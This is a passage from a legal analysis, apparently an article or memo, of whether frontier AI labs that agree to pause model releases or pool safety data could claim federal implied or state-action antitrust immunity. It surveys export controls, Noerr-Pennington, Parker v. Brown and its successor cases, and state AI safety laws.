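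The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions cited in the department's letter. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a specific set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter nevertheless covered foreign nationals from every country.

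This licence requirement came ten days after Trump disclaimed licensing in Executive Order 14409. The two can be reconciled because section 3(c) only prevents people from reading a licensing power into that section of the order, and section 5 preserves any authority an agency already has by law. The White House official who told Axios that the order bars mandatory licensing therefore overstated its effect.

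It is uncertain whether the export statute gave Commerce this power. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and releasing it to a foreign national within the United States can also count as one. Handing over a model's weights, the numbers that a lab adjusts in training, would probably qualify. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the weights. The Harvard essay argues that calling this a release is a considerable stretch, because the bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

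Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks the legal framework is at least plausible, because some of the models' answers could contain information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. But he notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and that the House passed a bill in January that would extend them to such use. The Harvard essay responds that the letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court in Washington on 23 June.

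Even if a court upheld the directive, it would do little to help the labs claim implied immunity. The department has authority over who may receive technology. That authority can affect when a model goes on sale, as it did for Anthropic, but it does not cover how fast a lab trains models in the United States or what it agrees with its rivals. The banks' immunity claim in *Hinds County* failed for a similar reason. The Internal Revenue Service regulated their contracts for tax purposes, but the lawsuit was about bid-rigging.

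The enforcement record is also short. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model for national security. The directive was one letter to one company, with no published standard, whereas *Gordon* involved years of rate reviews.

The directive also does not conflict with antitrust law. Suppose Commerce sent the same letter to labs A, B and C on the same day, and all three withdrew their models. A customer could not win a Section 1 suit, because each lab would have obeyed an order without making any agreement with the others. Then suppose Commerce lifted the order after three weeks, and the labs agreed to stay off the market for another six months. The expired order would not protect that agreement, which the labs would have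 made on their own.

### The results

No federal body or instrument satisfies the first question for an agreement between labs, and the others do not make up for it.

| Body or instrument | Does a statute give it power over the agreement? | Has it used that power? | Would antitrust law conflict with it? | Is the agreement at the centre of what it regulates? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | No; it tests models by agreement | It runs tests but has no regulatory power to use | No; it neither requires nor permits agreements between labs | No; it measures what models can do |
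| Executive Order 14409 | No; the framework is voluntary | No; officials may examine models that developers offer | No; the stated policy favours rapid deployment | No; it concerns cyber capabilities and early government access |
| Super Intelligence Force | No; it has no statute | No; it coordinates policy and will write a report | No | No |
| FTC | No; it can police a lab's conduct but cannot approve the agreement | It uses its general powers across the economy | No; it enforces antitrust law, and its statute preserves that law | No; it is not a regulator of AI development |
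| Commerce export controls | No; they cover exports and perhaps foreign use of a model | Once, against Anthropic, for less than three weeks | No; a lab can obey without agreeing anything with a rival | No; they concern foreign access to technology |

Export controls come closest to meeting the four factors, because they are the only item in the table that an agency has used to take a frontier model off the market. They still fall further short than the regulation in *Dahl*, where the SEC required filings about the buyouts the shareholders were challenging. The Commerce Department does not require AI labs to file their agreements with one another.

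### Labs that feel they cannot refuse

The table covers only legal powers. A lab could fairly object that the administration already decides which models the public may use, whatever the statutes provide, and that labs obey because they are afraid not to.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix Fable's vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. The export directive followed. Anthropic describes the danger differently, but any lab that heard Sacks's version would know what might happen if it turned down a request. Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI called this voluntary, but Roytburg and Nolan report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that the company did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

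Labs that decline to join the voluntary framework can also lose business. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for staying out, but that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab uses the phrase "backdoor licensing regime".

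The labs could combine this evidence with *Gordon*, where the Court treated the SEC's approval of fixed commissions much like an order to fix them. They might argue that a request nobody dares to refuse can also resemble an order.

The argument fails because the SEC's approval rested on a statute, and the Court was deciding how Congress wanted that statute to fit with antitrust law. Congress has made no such choice when officials get their way by hinting at export controls or lost contracts. Even an effective threat to use export powers gives officials no authority over agreements between competitors.

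Roytburg and Nolan report critics' objection that the informal regime has no published criteria and no process for appeal. This also counts against immunity, because a judge would have no reliable way to know what officials had permitted, and so could not tell whether an antitrust verdict contradicted them.

Officials have also pressured each lab separately. OpenAI did not need Anthropic's consent to limit GPT-5.6, and a lab that gives in to officials on its own has not violated Section 1. The labs would need immunity only for an agreement with one another, and there is no sign that officials demanded such an agreement.

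The best precedent for this argument is probably *Name.Space v. Network Solutions* (2000). Network Solutions controlled the master list of web domains such as .com under an agreement with the federal government. A rival wanted it to add hundreds of new ones. The government told Network Solutions not to, and the rival sued under antitrust law. A federal appeals court held that Network Solutions was immune because the terms of its agreement and the government's policies compelled it to refuse.

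The Network Solutions case shows that a contract with an agency can sometimes support immunity, so a lab's lawyers have reason to read its testing agreement carefully. But the government had been responsible for the domain system and had hired Network Solutions to run part of it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI develop their own commercial products. Network Solutions also acted alone, and its agreement required the refusal. If the White House leaves release decisions entirely to the companies, it has not compelled any of those decisions.

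### When the government asks for cooperation

The labs' fallback argument would be that the government knew about their cooperation and wanted it. The Supreme Court addressed this argument in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), after a price collapse in the oil industry during the Depression.

Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, industries could write codes of fair competition, and companies that followed an approved code were exempt from antitrust law. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, administered the oil code. In July 1934 he authorised a Socony-Vacuum executive to form committees to help settle local gasoline price wars.

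Small refiners were still selling surplus gasoline cheaply because they had nowhere to store it. Early in 1935 the major oil companies in the Midwest began buying this surplus. Each company was responsible for particular refiners, known in the industry as its "dancing partners". Prices rose, and the government later prosecuted the companies for price-fixing. They replied that federal officials had known about the buying programme and gone along with it.

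Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the Court that the companies would have gained no immunity even if government employees had known of the programme and "winked at" it or "tacitly approved" it. The Recovery Act set out how to get approval, and the companies had not obtained it. If informal approval were enough, he reasoned, antitrust policy would depend on "virtual volunteers" rather than on Congress or the officials to whom it had delegated authority.

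The Recovery Act also expired in June 1935, while the buying continued, and even a properly approved exemption would have given no protection after that. Douglas added that Congress might have chosen the same methods to pursue the same goals, but that private companies could not adopt them "without specific Congressional authority".

AI labs today would be in a weaker position than the oil companies were before June 1935. Ickes administered a statute with a route to immunity, though the companies failed to use it. Neither CAISI nor the Super Intelligence Force has the statutory power to give a lab formal approval for a pause.

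Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Each company promised to maintain internal controls on its models, have an internal team check them, hire an independent auditor and give oversight to an independent board committee. The signatories also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" for safety. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

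Most of this carries little antitrust risk, because a company can hire an auditor or set up a board committee without restraining anyone else. But Crowell & Moring warn that the promise to meet may raise antitrust concerns. Meeting is not illegal in itself, and courts would usually judge a genuine technical standard under the rule of reason. The labs would probably be safe if they agreed on a common way to test for biological risks, but the Accord would not be a defense if they agreed that nobody would release a more powerful model before the summer.

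The reasoning in *Socony-Vacuum* does not depend on the official's rank, so it applies to presidential approval as well as to a letter from Harold Ickes. A president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary agreement. The case also shows that official encouragement may not last, since the administration that prosecuted the oil companies was the one whose officials had encouraged them to stabilise prices.

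Official involvement still offers some protection. The Justice Department would find it embarrassing to prosecute executives for doing what the president had asked, and a jury might doubt that they had intended to break the law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recommends engaging with the government partly because the existing statutory safe harbours offer only partial protection. That is sensible advice for dealing with federal enforcers, but engagement does little to prevent lawsuits from customers, who can sue whether or not the White House approves.

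On 18 September, eleven days before the Accord, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent a nationwide class of subscribers.

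The plaintiffs date most of the alleged agreement to 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. Stan observes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that the complaint relies on these public statements. They may not be enough to prove an agreement, because an executive who praises a rival's essay has not necessarily promised to do anything. But the exchange would not help the companies claim government approval. Amodei wrote that officials should mediate "or at least enable" talks between labs by issuing a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to begin. Both remarks suggest that the companies knew they had no exemption.

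### Lobbying together

Competitors have a firm right to lobby the government together. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, protects joint efforts to influence legislation or official decisions, even when the lobbyists want a law that would hurt their rivals.

In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign against the trucking industry, partly through groups that appeared independent. They helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply, because Congress had not meant to regulate political activity and citizens must be free to tell officials what they want. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court extended this protection to lobbying of executive officials.

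Labs A, B and C may therefore jointly ask Congress for a mandatory pause. They may hire the same lobbyists, draft the bill and pay for advertisements supporting it. If Congress passes the bill, they are not liable under antitrust law for the lost sales that follow. Even the plaintiffs in the California case do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

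The labs may not begin the pause among themselves while they wait for the law. The clearest example is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Private lawyers in Washington, DC, who represented poor defendants thought the city paid them too little. In 1983 about a hundred of them together stopped taking new cases, and the city soon raised their fees. The lawyers argued that the boycott was political because its purpose was to obtain legislation.

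The Supreme Court ruled against the lawyers. In *Noerr*, any restraint on the truckers would have come from the government, whereas the lawyers had imposed their own restraint to get the government to act. They lost even though their cause had attracted sympathy and the FTC's own hearing judge had wanted to dismiss the case because city officials thought the boycott did more good than harm. Labs that jointly stopped releasing models to persuade Congress to regulate them would have much the same problem.

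Private standards can also fall outside the protection. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code. State and local governments routinely adopted that code as law. The steel makers argued that they had been lobbying, but the Court held that competitors who exercise decision-making power in a private association do not get Noerr-Pennington protection for the standard's effect in the market. The Accord's signatories therefore cannot protect a standard that keeps smaller developers out merely by hoping that the government will adopt it later.

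The Court noted in *Pennington* that a trial judge may sometimes admit evidence of protected lobbying to show the purpose of other conduct. A joint letter asking Congress for a six-month pause would be lawful, but if the labs all stopped work that month, a plaintiff might use the letter to help prove that they had agreed to stop.

### Foreign regulators

Relying on a foreign regulator would not help a lab either. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but developers take part voluntarily and the institute cannot penalise them. The European Union's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026, and the EU's AI Act allows fines and restrictions on sale. Neither body rests on an Act of Congress, so neither gives a court grounds to infer that Congress displaced antitrust law. A foreign law that required a lab to break American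 law might support a different defence, but one that merely permitted the conduct would not. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that Britain closely regulated their industry and that their conduct was lawful there. The Supreme Court let the antitrust claims go ahead because British law did not require them to do what American law prohibited. A lab that has to withhold a model in Europe can usually still sell it in the United States, so European rules would rarely create such a conflict.

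### The data pool and the pause agreement

The data pool fails the test for implied immunity. No statute gives CAISI or any other federal body power to decide what incident reports labs exchange, so antitrust law has no regulatory authority to conflict with. The pool hardly needs immunity, though, since most of it is probably lawful or exempt already. Sending CAISI copies of everything might make a judge view the pool more favorably and could help prove that its purpose was safety, but it would not change the legal test.

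The pause agreement fails at the same point, with worse consequences. Its central term bars any lab from resuming until all have clearance, but no federal body has statutory power to give that clearance. The labs could promise in the contract to wait for CAISI's approval, and CAISI could agree to run the tests, but a private contract cannot make it a regulator. Antitrust lawyers would see an agreement among competitors to restrict output until a government laboratory of their choosing said they could resume.

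The labs could improve their position by making separate commitments to the government. Lab A might sign an agreement with CAISI to withhold any model that failed a named test, without asking what B and C planned to do. That would be A's own decision, and if the agreement compelled A to hold a model back, its lawyers could cite *Name.Space*. The arrangement becomes risky if each lab signs only because it expects the others to sign. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them as recipients and asked for restrictions on cheap screenings. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court held that a judge could infer an agreement among them because each knew that the plan depended on the others.

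Bills before Congress would change the first factor by giving a federal body real authority. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). If developers agreed to pause before the department issued such an order, their agreement would still be private.

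## When a state's policy protects private cooperation

With no federal regulator to rely on, the labs might turn to a state. State-action immunity protects private companies from federal antitrust law if the state has plainly chosen to displace competition (clear articulation) and its officials review the companies' decisions (active supervision). A court looks for evidence that the state itself decided to limit competition, whereas for implied immunity it looks for a conflict between two Acts of Congress.

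### California's raisins

Raisin prices crashed after the First World War even as growers planted more, and in 1933 California passed a law to prop up farm prices, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) recount in *American Constitutionalism*. Ten growers could ask for a marketing programme in their area. A nine-member state commission then held a public hearing and decided whether to allow one. If it did, a committee drawn mainly from the growers' nominees drafted the terms, which the commission could approve or change after another hearing. The programme took effect only if 65 per cent of the growers, owning 51 per cent of the land in production, agreed.

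Under the programme for the 1940 crop, a grower could sell only 30 per cent of his standard raisins through ordinary channels. The committee took control of the rest, and anyone who sold raisins without permission committed a crime. The price to growers rose almost at once from $45 a ton to $55 or more. Nearly all the raisins Americans ate came from this area, so most of the people who bore the cost lived in other states.

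A grower and packer named Brown, who had expected to sell 3,000 tons that season, sued to stop the programme. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Parker v. Brown* (1943), Chief Justice Harlan Stone assumed that the programme would have violated the Sherman Act if the growers had arranged it privately. But its force came from "the legislative command of the state". The Sherman Act does not mention state governments, and its sponsor had said it targeted "business combinations". Stone thought courts should not lightly assume that Congress meant to take away a state's control over its own officials.

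The growers had asked for the programme, helped to write it and voted for it, so it looked much like a cartel. Stone answered that the commission had adopted the programme and the state enforced it, and that the growers' vote was only a condition the state had attached to its own regulation. He added that a state cannot create immunity merely by permitting private parties to break the Sherman Act or by calling their conduct legal.

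### Wine prices and the two conditions

In later cases, the Court had to decide how much a state must do for a private restraint to count as the state's own. In 1975 it refused immunity for fee schedules that Virginia's state bar enforced, because the state's supreme court had not required them. A year later it refused immunity where a state agency had passively accepted an electricity company's tariff. But in 1977 it held that Arizona's ban on lawyers' advertising was immune from the Sherman Act, because the state's supreme court had adopted the ban and re-examined it in disciplinary cases.

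The Court drew these decisions together in a case about wine. California required wine producers and wholesalers to file their prices with the state and barred wholesalers from selling to retailers at any other price. One wholesaler's posted price bound every other wholesaler in the same trading area. In July 1978 the state charged Midcal Aluminum, a wholesaler in southern California, with selling 27 cases of Gallo wine below the filed price. Midcal admitted it and challenged the pricing system in court. Midcal won, and an association of liquor retailers appealed, though the state did not.

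In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980), Justice Lewis Powell set out the U.S. Supreme Court's two conditions for antitrust immunity. A restraint must be "clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed as state policy", and the state must actively supervise the policy. California met the first condition because its statute plainly aimed to let producers control resale prices.

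California failed the supervision requirement. The state did not set the prices or review whether they were reasonable. It did not regulate the terms of the producers' contracts, monitor the market or re-examine the programme. It only punished wholesalers who departed from prices that private companies had chosen. Powell wrote that a state could not defeat the national policy of competition by casting a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price-fixing.

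Midcal had to obey the wine law, but the system still had no immunity, because a state can enforce an arrangement without supervising it. If a state fined any lab that broke a pause agreement but let the labs write the agreement themselves, it would repeat California's mistake. New York made a similar mistake with a law on minimum mark-ups for liquor. According to the Justice Department, the state's highest court followed the wine case and found too little supervision there as well.

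A state that wants to limit competition can always do so directly. Powell noted that some states completely control liquor distribution, and he thought they would be immune because they had replaced the market with their own power.

### How plainly the state must choose

The Court explained clear articulation in two decisions in March 1985. In *Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference v. United States*, trucking companies in four southern states had formed bureaus that proposed joint rates to state commissions. The states allowed this but did not require it, and any company could propose its own rate. The Justice Department argued that the truckers should lose because they could have obeyed antitrust law by filing separately.

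The Court disagreed. It held that a state can clearly articulate a policy that permits anticompetitive conduct without compelling it. A stricter rule might reduce competition, because states that wanted to protect joint rate-setting would have to make it compulsory. Three of the states had expressly permitted joint proposals. Mississippi's statute did not mention them, but the legislature had told a commission to set trucking rates, and the Court thought this showed a clear intention to replace competition with regulation. The government had conceded that all four states actively supervised the rates, so the decision does not show that permission is enough by itself.

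The other case, *Town of Hallie v. City of Eau Claire*, was about sewage treatment in Wisconsin. Eau Claire refused to treat waste from neighbouring towns unless their landowners agreed to become part of the city. The towns claimed that the city was using its monopoly over treatment to take their business in collecting and transporting sewage. State law let cities build sewage systems and choose which areas to serve. The Court held that the legislature did not have to mention competition, because anticompetitive effects were a foreseeable result of the power it had given cities.

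Some courts then read "foreseeable" too broadly. A 1941 Georgia law let local governments create public hospital authorities, and the state eventually gave those authorities 27 powers, including the power to buy hospitals. One authority owned the main hospital in Albany and leased it to a private non-profit group for $1 a year. In 2010 the group arranged for the authority to buy the only other hospital in the county. Together the two hospitals had 86 per cent of the market for the relevant hospital services in six counties.

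The FTC sued to stop the purchase. An appeals court agreed that the deal would substantially lessen competition, but found it immune because Georgia's legislature could reasonably have anticipated that hospital authorities would buy competing hospitals. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System, Inc.* (2013). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Georgia had given the authorities general corporate powers but not permission to use them anticompetitively.

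The Court reasoned that the loss of competition must be the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the power the legislature granted. A hospital authority can buy a town's only hospital, or buy one and leave plenty of competitors, so buying hospitals does not ordinarily create a monopoly. The Court, as quoted by JD Supra, distinguished the power to acquire hospitals from a policy of letting authorities make acquisitions "that will substantially lessen competition".

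This reasoning leaves the trucking case intact. Mississippi had chosen to regulate trucking rates and had put a commission in charge of them, while Georgia had given hospital authorities the sorts of powers companies generally have. A state that takes no position on the restraint has not chosen to displace competition either. The FTC made this point in a brief, relying on a 1982 decision in which the Court held that a state's "mere neutrality" towards a city's actions was not enough.

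### Who has to meet which condition

The conditions depend on who imposed the restraint. A state legislature acts as the state itself, so its laws need no further authority. Cities do not have that status, but in *Hallie* the Court excused them from supervision because voters can remove their leaders and a city is unlikely to have joined a private price-fixing scheme.

| Who makes the anticompetitive decision | Clear articulation | Active supervision |
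| --- | --- | --- |
| The state legislature, or the state's supreme court acting as a lawmaker | Not needed | Not needed |
| A city | Needed | Not needed |
| An ordinary state agency | Needed | Probably not needed; the Court said so in *Hallie* without deciding it |
| A state board controlled by people who work in the industry | Needed | Needed |
| Private companies | Needed | Needed |

Frontier labs belong in the last row. They could not move to a higher row by persuading a city to approve their agreement, as a dispute in Seattle shows. In 2015 the city passed an ordinance that let drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft bargain collectively over their pay. In *Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle* (2018), a federal appeals court held that the arrangement had no antitrust immunity. Washington State had allowed its cities to regulate taxis and similar services, but it had not clearly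 authorised drivers and companies to agree on prices. Because private parties would set those prices, the state also had to supervise the arrangement, but only a city official would have reviewed the agreements.

As with a federal order, labs would need no immunity to obey a state law that told them exactly what to do. State-action immunity matters when the state leaves a decision to the labs, such as which test to use or how long to stop.

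### A hospital review and a 30-day deadline

Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, an Oregon town of about 10,000 people with one hospital. He turned down a partnership in the local clinic, whose doctors made up most of the hospital's staff, and opened a competing practice. Clinic doctors later took part in a hospital review of his work, and he resigned when he seemed likely to lose his right to practise there. He sued, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which the trial court tripled.

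An appeals court threw out the award because Oregon required hospitals to carry out such reviews. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled for Patrick. State officials could check that the hospital had a review procedure and learn that it had removed a doctor, but they could not overturn its decision. Oregon's judges, if they could review the decision at all, would ask only whether the hospital had followed a fair procedure and had enough evidence. The Court held that state officials must "have and exercise power" to review particular anticompetitive acts and reject those that do not fit the state's policy.

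Like the engineers, the doctors made a safety argument. They warned that the threat of antitrust suits would discourage doctors from taking part in peer review, which protects patients. The Court answered that they were challenging the wisdom of applying antitrust law to medicine and should take that challenge to the legislature. In 1986 Congress had limited damages in suits over many such reviews, but too late to help the clinic.

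In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), state officials had the power to intervene that Oregon's officials had lacked, but they seldom used it. Title insurers, which protect home buyers against defects in a seller's ownership, set joint prices for title searches through private rating bureaus. The bureaus filed the prices with state insurance officials, and the prices took effect unless the state objected within a fixed period, such as 30 days. Officials checked some filings for arithmetic and others not at all. In one case they asked for more information and waited seven years for it while the prices stayed in force.

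The Court denied immunity in Wisconsin and Montana and sent the claims about Connecticut and Arizona back to the appeals court. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the test was "whether the anticompetitive scheme is the State's own", not how well the regulation worked. A deadline for objections does not by itself defeat immunity, but the companies must prove that officials really examined the prices. An official's unused power to object does not count as a decision.

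Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states filed a brief supporting the FTC, even though the insurers had presented their case as a defence of states' rights. The states had good reason, because if regulating an industry always created immunity, a state could not regulate without giving up the protection of federal antitrust law. Strict conditions for immunity let a state choose when to give up that protection, and they make clear to voters who is responsible.

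Under *Ticor*, a state regulator's inaction carries much less weight than the SEC's did in *NASD*, an implied immunity case. The Supreme Court in *NASD* treated more than three decades of SEC silence as an informed judgement that the mutual funds' restrictions were appropriate, but a state insurance office's silence did not help the title insurers in *Ticor*. The *Ticor* standard is also stricter than the McCarran-Ferguson Act's exemption for insurers, which depends on state regulation but does not require proof of active supervision.

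### The dentists who regulated dentistry

The labs might most naturally propose a state board that includes their own experts. North Carolina regulated dentists this way. Six of the eight members of its dental board had to be practising dentists, and other dentists elected them. No public official could remove an elected member.

Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s and earned substantial fees from it. By 2003 non-dentists were offering the service for less, and dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. State law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry. The board could have proposed a rule, which an independent state commission would have reviewed, or asked a court to stop the non-dentists. Instead it sent them at least 47 letters on official paper ordering them to stop, many of which warned that practising dentistry without a licence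 was a crime. The board also suggested that shopping-centre operators consider expelling whitening kiosks, and the non-dentists left the market.

The FTC brought a case against the board in 2010. The board claimed to be protecting the public, but the FTC found a wealth of evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board also argued that, as a state agency, it needed no supervision. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three, in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Kennedy, again writing for the majority, held that a board needs active supervision if a controlling number of its decision-makers work in the occupation it regulates. He was concerned that people in the dentists' position can confuse their own interests with the state's goals without noticing, though he did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

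The dental board did not claim that anyone had supervised it, so the Court had no system of supervision to assess. Kennedy wrote that the inquiry is flexible and that officials need not manage every decision from day to day. But he listed four requirements that apply in every case:

- The supervisor must review the substance of the anticompetitive decision, and not only the procedure that produced it.
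- The supervisor must have power to veto or change particular decisions so that they fit state policy.
- The supervisor must actually decide, since the mere potential for supervision is not enough.
- The supervisor must not be an active participant in the market.

Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas joined, thought the case should have been easy because the legislature had created the board, defined its powers and made it a state agency. States had put practitioners on medical and dental boards since before the Sherman Act. He also pointed out that the raisin programme in *Parker* was designed to benefit growers and could not start without their consent, yet the Court had not asked whether the growers had captured it.

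Alito makes a good historical point. The majority's best reply is that California's commission, which was not simply a committee of raisin growers, had to approve the growers' programme before it took effect, while nobody outside the dental board approved its letters. The disagreement hardly matters for the labs, because Alito accepted that private parties need active supervision and objected only to treating a state agency like a private party.

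The dissent also warned that states would not know what a "controlling number" was, or whether a dentist who stopped practising while on the board was still active in the market. Many boards wanted answers to such questions. The California Board of Occupational Therapy's *Agenda Item 20* (2016), for example, gave board members the decision, a state attorney general's opinion and new guidance from the FTC's staff.

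### What supervision looks like in practice

The FTC's (2015) staff guidance, published eight months after the decision, answers several of Alito's questions strictly. A minority can control a board. If a board has four outsiders and three electricians but needs five votes to make a rule, the electricians have a veto, so the board needs supervision. The same may be true if the outsiders routinely defer to the electricians. Someone who suspends her practice to serve on the board still counts as a market participant. On that view, an engineer who took leave from a lab to sit on a state AI board and intended to go back would count too.

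The staff look for evidence that the supervisor gathered the information needed to judge the proposal, for example through hearings, public comments and studies. They also look for evidence that it assessed the proposal's merits against the standards the legislature set, and that it issued a written decision approving, changing or rejecting the proposal, with reasons. The written decision helps prove that a real review took place and makes the state publicly answerable for the restraint.

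All this must happen before the restraint takes effect. In the staff's view, if companies follow an agreement for months before officials approve it, the approval does not protect what they did during those months.

In the guidance's main example, a dental board recommends a rule that only dentists may whiten teeth. A separate state agency notifies dentists, their competitors and the public. It obtains the board's full record, studies of the health risks, and information about prices and availability. It holds a hearing, or relies on a suitable one the board has already held, and then issues a reasoned decision. The rule has no effect until the agency approves it.

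The staff wrote these examples for licensing boards, but private companies also need active supervision for antitrust immunity, so the examples are useful to a lab. The table adapts them to a state AI safety office that oversees an agreement between labs.

| What the state does | Is it active supervision? |
| --- | --- |
| An official attends the labs' meetings and comments, but cannot overrule them | No |
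| An official has one vote among several on the labs' joint committee | No |
| The state attorney general gives the labs regular legal advice | No |
| The office has a veto, but approves every proposal after a cursory look | No |
| The office checks that the labs followed the right procedure, and nothing else | No |
| People who work for the labs control the office | No |
| An independent office studies the terms, hears from customers and smaller rivals, and approves or changes them in writing before they take effect | Yes, if it has legal authority to do so |

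The guidance gives the views of FTC staff and binds neither the Commission nor the courts. The staff advise that a legislature should generally leave its boards subject to antitrust law, and should let them restrict competition only when there is a credible risk of harm. Frontier AI might well pose such a risk, but under the staff's advice the state has to make that judgement.

A defendant with a good claim to immunity may still have to go through a trial. SmileDirectClub, which sold teeth aligners, sued members of Georgia's dental board over a rule about digital scans of patients' mouths. When the trial judge refused to dismiss the case, the board members tried to appeal immediately. In *SmileDirectClub v. Battle* (2021), a federal appeals court held that they had to wait, reasoning that *Parker* concerns how far the Sherman Act reaches and does not give defendants a right to avoid trial.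 Labs that lost an early ruling on immunity in that court's jurisdiction would face years of litigation before they could appeal it.

### A checklist for state-action immunity

A lab that wants to rely on a state's policy should be able to answer yes to each of these questions before it acts on the agreement.

1. Is there a state statute on the subject? A city's ordinance or a friendly letter from an agency will not do. A governor's support may not either, since the Supreme Court left open in 1984 whether a governor counts as the state in the way a legislature does.
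2. Did the legislature choose to displace competition in the activity that the agreement restricts? It need not have used those words or made the agreement compulsory, but the restraint must be an ordinary result of the power it granted.
3. Can a state official veto or change the particular terms on which the labs have agreed?
4. Is that official independent of the labs and their competitors?
5. Did the official examine the substance of the terms and approve them before they took effect?
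6. Does the approval cover what the labs are now doing? If they extend a three-month pause to six months, they need a new decision.
7. Is there a written record that would prove all this to a judge?

If the answer to every question is yes, state-action immunity would defeat a federal antitrust claim. But the immunity limits only federal antitrust law, so a customer in another state could still try to sue under that state's own antitrust statute.

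The usual error is to stop at the second question. Suppose a state passes a law that encourages frontier developers to "cooperate to reduce catastrophic risk" and requires them to send an annual report to a safety office. Labs A, B and C make the pause agreement, cite the law in the agreement's first paragraph and file their report on time. The labs might point to *Southern Motor Carriers*, where permission was enough for clear articulation.

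The states in the truckers' case had either expressly permitted joint rate proposals or put an agency in charge of rates. The hypothetical law does neither. Labs can cooperate on safety in many ways that don't restrict competition, including the data pool, so a halt in training and sales is not the ordinary result of encouraging cooperation. Georgia's hospital authority lost for much the same reason.

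Clearer wording would solve only part of the problem. If the legislature amended the law to expressly allow competing developers to agree to stop releasing dangerous models, the labs could probably show clear articulation. But the labs themselves would still have chosen the test, the length of the pause and the conditions for resuming, and the safety office would only have received a report. Until a state official with power to refuse those terms has examined and approved them, the labs have only the kind of authorisation that Stone said in 1943 was not enough.

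## Testing the state AI laws against the two conditions

California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for frontier AI, and California has added two statutes about the organisations that audit it. These laws deal almost entirely with what each lab must do by itself, such as publishing a safety plan, reporting an incident or hiring an auditor. If labs A, B and C want to act together, the laws do very little to help them meet either condition of state-action immunity.

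### Complying alone and agreeing how to comply

A lab that obeys a state law on its own needs no antitrust immunity. From 2028, for instance, Illinois will require large labs to hire an independent auditor every year, which each lab can do alone. An antitrust question arises only if labs agree with each other on something the law leaves open, such as how strict the auditor's tests should be or what they will all do with a model that fails.

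California's SB 53 even lets a single lab bind itself without anyone else's consent. A large lab must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can fine it if it does not. Lab A could write into its framework that it will withhold for 90 days any model that fails a named test. Labs B and C could then decide whether to make similar promises, knowing that the state can enforce A's. This is weaker than a contract, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation and A can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

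The method works only if each lab decides alone. If the three labs negotiate the wording and publish identical promises on the same day, a plaintiff could use the frameworks as evidence of an agreement. California's power to fine a lab that broke its promise would not give the labs immunity, because state enforcement of privately chosen terms was not enough in *Midcal*.

### SB 53: safety frameworks and incident reports

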